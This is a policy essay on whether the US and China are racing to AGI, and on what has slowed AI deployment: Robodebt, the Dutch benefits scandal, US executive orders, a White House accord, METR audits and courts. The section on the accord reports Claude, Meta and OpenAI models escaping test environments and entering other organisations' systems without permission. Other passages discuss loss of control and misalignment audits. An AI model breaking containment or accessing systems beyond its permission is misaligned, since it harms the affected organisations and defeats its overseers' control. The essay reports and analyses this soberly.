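It is hard to tell whether the Chinese government is holding back by choice or for lack of chips. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that China puts state control and adoption first, but that the Chinese and American governments both believe the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades. If Chinese leaders believe that, they may start racing once they have enough computing power. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme, although Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to hide. For now, American companies are racing each other to build the best model, Chinese companies are about half a year behind, and neither government has organised its policy around getting to AGI first.

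### Putting AI to use

China's AI Plus and the American AI Action Plan show that both governments want AI to spread. China's Five-Year Plan treats AI as a technology for the whole economy and doesn't focus only on the frontier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*. China's problems explain much of its interest in spreading AI. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, which VandeHei thinks is one reason for its interest in robots.

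China leads the United States by some measures of adoption and trails by others. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, and according to one forecast, China will add almost six times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States over five years. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment. But China also has an enormous manufacturing industry, so it would buy many robots even if its manufacturers were no more inclined to use them than American ones. Its use of cloud computing, which makes it easier for offices to run AI, is less than half the American level. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on the main website for sharing them, but those downloads reflect popularity with programmers worldwide rather than adoption in China.

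"Race" is also a misleading word for adoption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word only for contests with a clear end and note that there is no "GDP race". An American hospital that starts using AI does not stop a Chinese hospital from doing the same a year later, and the Chinese hospital can even learn from the American one's mistakes. The exception is selling AI abroad, where early customers may stay with their first supplier. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, focuses on that exception and argues that the outcome will depend largely on who innovates and wins users worldwide fastest.

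### Equipping armed forces

The word "race" fits military AI best, because the governments themselves order the systems and each plans against the other. Pete Hegseth used the word in his January strategy, and President Trump's June memorandum cited competitors' actions to justify faster adoption. China's new Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes.

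The American and Chinese militaries mostly compete in drones, targeting, logistics and cyber operations. None of these requires AGI, and a good drone program can run on a small model years behind the frontier. A military race is therefore weak evidence of a race to AGI, though a government used to a military race may more readily believe that there is also a race to AGI.

### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

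Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks adoption matters most in the long run. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he tests two explanations of why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. The familiar explanation is that a country invents a new industry, dominates it, and earns large profits before others catch up. Ding finds more support for the other explanation, that the winner spreads a general-purpose technology (one that improves work in many industries) more widely than its rivals do.

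In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. American factories in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could work with them. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did. Ding attributes this to computers spreading further through the American economy, which had more people trained to use them.

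This kind of growth takes decades. If AI follows the same pattern, having the best model six months early brings little benefit, while a shortage of people who can apply AI could hold a country back for a generation. A government that accepts the theory should hurry to train people and connect its records, but has little reason to shorten a safety test. A premature deployment could even slow adoption if a well-known failure made hospitals or banks distrust AI. Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so Beijing's emphasis on adoption may be an attempt to fix a weakness.

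The theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and AI may spread faster than machine tools did. Chinese cities, for example, installed DeepSeek within weeks. AI could also need fewer trained people if it can do a job by itself. An AI that did most scientific research might let its owner get far ahead before the technology had spread at all. Katzke and Futerman similarly apply their own argument only to superintelligence, and accept that other states could probably keep up militarily if AI spreads as gradually as earlier technologies did.

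### The three premises of the argument for racing

Supporters of a race to AGI usually argue that AGI is near, that the first state to control it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival's victory would be intolerable. They also assume that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts have moved earlier since. In the RAND and Pennsylvania essays by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. If AGI arrives late, there is less reason to hurry, because a six-month lead now is weak evidence of who will be ahead in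 2045.

Katzke and Futerman argue that for AI to give a country a decisive advantage, it must increase military power very quickly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and it must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. That would be a large advantage in drones or aircraft, but a country five years behind could still launch nuclear missiles.

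*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might help stop those missiles by revealing where submarines are hiding, locating mobile launchers, or making missile defence work. James Fearon replies in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its controls from outside networks. The attacker could also never test the whole plan in advance, and could lose several cities if it made one mistake. Fearon's argument is persuasive for any AI that people can now describe, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do.

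The third premise is mainly about dictatorship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian government with vastly better AI than anyone else might watch and control its people so well that nobody could ever remove it, and might impose the same system abroad. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, and that if nobody can control the AI, it hardly matters which country built it.

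### What racing could cost the winner

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises about power and argue that these premises make a race self-defeating. A state would have to avoid three dangers to benefit from winning.

The first risk is war. If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China has reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand what was at stake, which the supporters' own premises rule out; if the project stayed secret, which its size makes unlikely; or if China thought it could still win, which would mean that the United States might lose.

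The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival could also defeat the country that built it. Progress fast enough to give a decisive lead would also leave the least time to find and correct faults. The third danger is that, if the developers keep control, a few people in the winning country could use the AI to take power from everyone else.

If a state had an 80% chance of avoiding each of these dangers, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three, before counting the chance that it loses the race. The 80% is invented, but the example shows how modest risks at each stage can make racing a very bad bet.

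Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rapid change could cause a series of disruptions that together overwhelm society, or that people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. The risks of racing have different causes, so someone who thinks AI will obey its developers still has to worry about war. They also dispute the assumption that a rival is sure to race, arguing that an American programme to win would make a Chinese one more likely. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much lower risk.

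Some evidence suggests that competition already shortens testing. Brundage writes that by 2025 outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new frontier model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for months. Better procedures could explain part of the change, but then companies should also be fixing more known problems before release. As evidence against this, Brundage points to OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. This evidence concerns companies competing for customers, so it doesn't show that rivalry between states has the same effect.

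One weakness of *The Manhattan Trap* is that its argument applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to give a large but limited edge can favour speed without accepting that China would go to war over it, but also has less to fear from coming second. Katzke and Futerman also claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Pennsylvania essays, think military and civilian AI often function identically, which makes ordinary arms control very difficult. The most capable systems of 2026 are commercial products, which supports their view.

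### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers an alternative to both a race and a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

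Under this strategy, a state would use spies and satellites to watch its rivals' AI projects. If a project seemed close to giving a rival dominance, the state would warn the rival to stop. If the rival continued, the state would secretly interfere with the model's training, then attack the data centre through its computer networks, and as a last resort bomb it. Since every state would expect this response, none would gain by trying for dominance. To keep a crisis from growing into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

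Hendrycks and colleagues think such deterrence already exists in rough form. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a project, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over a data centre whose work looks harmless. The line that a rival must not cross is also unclear. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, a state's attempt to build superintelligence may involve almost the same work as a company training its next chatbot. And a government that fears sabotage might hide its project or rush to finish it.

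Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep AI chips away from terrorists, make more chips at home, and adopt AI weapons, which they consider increasingly essential to military strength. A government following their advice could give up a rush to superintelligence and still deploy ordinary military AI quickly.

### What supporters of speed reply

Aschenbrenner answers the safety objection by proposing that the United States build a lead and then use it to make its AI safer. A country a year ahead can pause for six months and still be first, while one level with its rival can't. There is some evidence that leaders will do this. Anthropic's six-week postponement in November 2026 used up about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers. But Anthropic made that decision itself, and a president worried about China might have pressed it to go ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little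 sign that the Trump administration would give up part of a lead for alignment.

Faster progress might also help safety research directly. Researchers can't be sure that a method for controlling a weak model will work on a strong one until they have a strong one to study, and better models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the better arguments for speed. The argument supports building advanced models to study them, but this does not require deploying them widely before the studies are done.

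Kreps's case for shortening the uncertain period before AGI is different because it doesn't depend on America winning. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 while they were unsure of each other's nuclear strength. A shorter period before AGI would leave less time for mistakes that could cause similar crises. Once AGI arrives, it might help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

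Kreps assumes, however, that governments can observe each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She acknowledges that a state that shares this information could lose out to one that doesn't. If racing makes both sides more secretive, as Rendall and colleagues expect, it would remove the openness her argument depends on. Her argument therefore supports sharing information more than it supports speed.

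### The missile gap

States can also start a race because they wrongly think they are losing one. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies could see very little of the Soviet missile programme, so they estimated what Soviet factories could build. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made things worse by boasting that his country was producing missiles like sausages.

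The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. After American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

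By then the mistaken belief in a missile gap had helped to justify a huge American build-up, which continued after the error came to light and contributed to an arms race. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union later overtook the American total of long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

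Some researchers see the same pattern in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says the idea that China is racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some of the people who spread it sincerely believe it, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Their interests don't prove them wrong. The Soviet Union really could build intercontinental missiles, and China may yet decide to race for AGI.

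Americans know more about Chinese AI today than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1958, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and anyone can test them. Chinese planners are worse informed about American AI, because most leading American models are closed and outsiders can't test unreleased ones. American officials also boast about their lead, as Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles, and Chinese leaders who believe them may decide that they have to catch up.

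## What makes states slow down

Even governments that want AI quickly sometimes delay it because of a scandal at home, fear of what a new model can do, a rival's offer to hold back too, or a court order. These pressures slow deployment only if people start using a system later than they otherwise would. Often the date stays the same and the only change is more paperwork, which may make the system safer but isn't evidence of a delay.

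### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's welfare department used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The system averaged a person's income from tax records over the fortnights those records covered, then compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, they would truthfully report no income while on benefits. But the system would average their earnings to A$500 a fortnight over the whole year, so they would appear to have hidden A$500 each fortnight on benefits.

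The department asked such people to explain the difference and billed those who couldn't. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about A$751 million of that money. A public inquiry heard that the scheme led to at least three suicides, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

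Ministers expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In late 2014, before the launch, government lawyers had warned that income averaging might not fit the law, which required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Officials then left averaging out of the proposal they sent to Cabinet and falsely wrote that the way they assessed income would not change. The government appears to have deployed the program early under pressure to save money, with no foreign rival involved. More software testing might not have helped, because the program did what its designers wanted and the fault was legal.

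Correcting the error took much longer than making it. A tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The government stopped in November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court, and paid A$112 million in a first settlement in 2021. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also uncovered documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen.

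Those documents led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. Many victims can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. Those who seek more must show what they lost. The last of them should receive their money by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The two settlements could cost A$660.5 million in total, on top of the debts the government had to repay.

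### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare, and for more than a decade before 2019 it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. Officials read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 in a year but could not prove a €100 payment to the nursery might have to repay the whole €10,000.

From 2013, a computer model helped choose which parents officials checked. It had learned from past cases to give each application a risk score, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing what had raised their scores, as Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). For part of that time, the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Foreign parents were therefore more likely to be checked, and the all-or-nothing rule could then turn a small mistake into a ruinous debt.

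The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, or about €1.2 billion before any larger claims. By 2022 officials expected redress to cost more than €5 billion in total, and later estimates were higher. Some families were still waiting for full compensation in 2025.

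### What changed after the scandals

Both governments abandoned the practices that had caused the harm, but the effect on later systems is harder to trace. In December 2023, the Netherlands told its ministries that staff should in principle not use chatbots such as ChatGPT unless the government had a contract for them. It relaxed this rule in April 2025, so some officials got the tools about 16 months late. The benefits scandal may have had little to do with the delay, because the stated reasons for the rule were privacy and copyright.

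Australia soon made a similar mistake. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the benefits of jobseekers who had not met their obligations. Until 2024, an automated process kept cancelling payments without anyone using that discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2025) counted 964 people who had lost benefits this way.

The government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind these penalties. The review, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the court case on Robodebt. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returned part of its fee. The corrected version appeared in October.

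Nobody is known to have lost benefits because of Deloitte's errors, so the case is minor compared with Robodebt. But the review was meant to provide assurance, and officials could have trusted an automated penalty system partly because of invented evidence. The embarrassment did not slow adoption, and in November 2025 the Australian government published a plan to give every public servant access to generative AI.

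Australia's privacy law will change on 10 December 2026, seven years after Robodebt ended. Organisations that use computers to make important decisions about people will have to explain this in their privacy policies. The new rule may help a victim complain, but it doesn't require anyone to test a system before using it.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

The US government became more cautious about frontier models in 2026 largely because they had become so good at hacking. When Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos could find flaws in software, the company and the government first tried to limit who could use it. As Klare recounts, experts soon realised that other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar models or would before long. Keeping one model away from attackers would achieve little unless defenders used the delay to repair their systems.

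Much of the 2 June executive order is about those repairs. The White House gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order is also meant to speed up deployment for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which agencies must help to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

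Only the order's voluntary 30-day review could delay deployment, and it applies only to "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets, using secret tests. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

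Agencies had until 1 August to design this procedure. The clearest delay of the summer, a 13-day restricted preview of GPT-5.6, was over by then. Officials had asked OpenAI for the restricted preview, and they might have done so without the order.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, which get powerful models before their competitors do. The Federation wants government-funded research centres to act as independent assessors and the national standards institute to publish criteria for partners. It accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

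### The Accord on Super Intelligence

A series of accidents followed. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond the systems meant to contain them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

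On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. On a single page, plus a page of signatures, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
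2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

None of the layers requires a company to hold a model back while it fixes a problem, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has argued for slower development, signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

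OpenAI announced products that let AI act more independently on the day of the signing. The same day, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that staff had raised safety concerns long before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed them. A board committee like the one the accord describes might have heard those warnings and postponed a release, but it would have had to choose to postpone while OpenAI's rivals were releasing models.

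In early October Trump launched the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have such a body, FINRA, which can fine its members or bar them from the industry. If the AI companies gave theirs the power to block an unready model, the accord could begin to affect when models are released.

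### How much an outside audit can establish

An auditor can justify a delay only with evidence about how dangerous a model is, and that evidence is still weak. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

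The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for any government that relies on such reports. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, its safety record provides little reassurance about a more capable successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions, but their review was still a weak check on the company because it could have suppressed the findings.

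METR had much more access for a second review, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Companies use such thresholds to decide when to take more care, which is difficult if they can't tell whether a model has reached one. Neither review is known to have delayed a model.

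### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn. In Washington on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump resisted them to preserve America's lead.

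Two days later, both governments published statements promising a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

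The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a later interview in which Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described an agreement on military AI in two different ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second.

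In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026). Voice of America (2026) reported that the military agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

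| Subject | What the two sides said | In writing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both announced it | Both governments' statements of 26 September |
| Dialogue on AI | Both announced it for November | Both governments' statements of 26 September |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Bessent's prepared remarks of 10 November |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent announced it; China spoke of human control in general | No joint text |

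An earlier promise was narrower but firmer. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement also set up no inspections, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could cite it to the other.

The 2026 talks do not require either country to postpone a deployment. The incident channel could still prevent a crisis if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese network, and Beijing mistook this for an attack. The channel would be much less useful for enforcing a pause, because restraint in the game-theory models depends on being able to detect cheating by a rival, and each government decides what to report.

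Sharing test methods might do more for safety, since a country can use a better test without trusting the country that invented it. But better tests could also let both countries deploy sooner. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These restrictions may slow Chinese deployment more than anything the two leaders agreed on.

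### Voters

People in many countries are uneasy about AI. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2025) found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

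Such answers may have little effect at elections, where voters also care about prices, housing and much else. Australia's government won the 2019 election while Robodebt was running. The Dutch prime minister's party gained a seat in March 2021, two months after his cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal. A change of government can still matter, though. The party that won Australia's next election, in 2022, set up the royal commission into Robodebt.

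Voters have more influence when AI affects the place where they live. Data Center Watch (2025), which tracks campaigns against data centres, found that local opposition had helped to block $18 billion of American projects by March 2025 and to delay another $46 billion. Residents mostly objected to noise, water use and electricity bills. Their campaigns can leave companies with less computing power than they planned, but don't make them test their models for longer.

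Elected politicians have also kept stricter rules possible. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote did not delay the release of any model, but it left US states free to pass laws that could.

### Courts and binding law

Courts usually act after a system is in use, because somebody has to bring a case. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ended the use of SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal records to look for possible fraud. SyRI's legal basis dated from 2014. The judges found that the system did too little to protect privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. A ruling like this can make officials more careful with the next system, but it comes too late for people the first one has already investigated.

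A law can work sooner if it applies before a model is released, but many AI laws mainly require developers to produce documents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for a company of that size.

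European privacy law has delayed a widely used AI product. In June 2024, Meta was preparing to train its models on Europeans' public posts and to launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Meta under EU law, asked it to wait. Meta stopped the training and held back the assistant. Meta AI reached EU countries in March 2025, at first with fewer functions than in the United States.

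The Irish regulator had far more leverage than California has under SB 53. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $5.4 billion for Meta based on its 2023 revenue. The regulator also acted before the launch, when Meta could still delay it.

The delay was about personal data, and nobody used it to test whether the assistant gave reliable answers. Meta did make it easier for Europeans to object to the use of their posts, and announced that training would begin in May 2025. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused and Meta went ahead.
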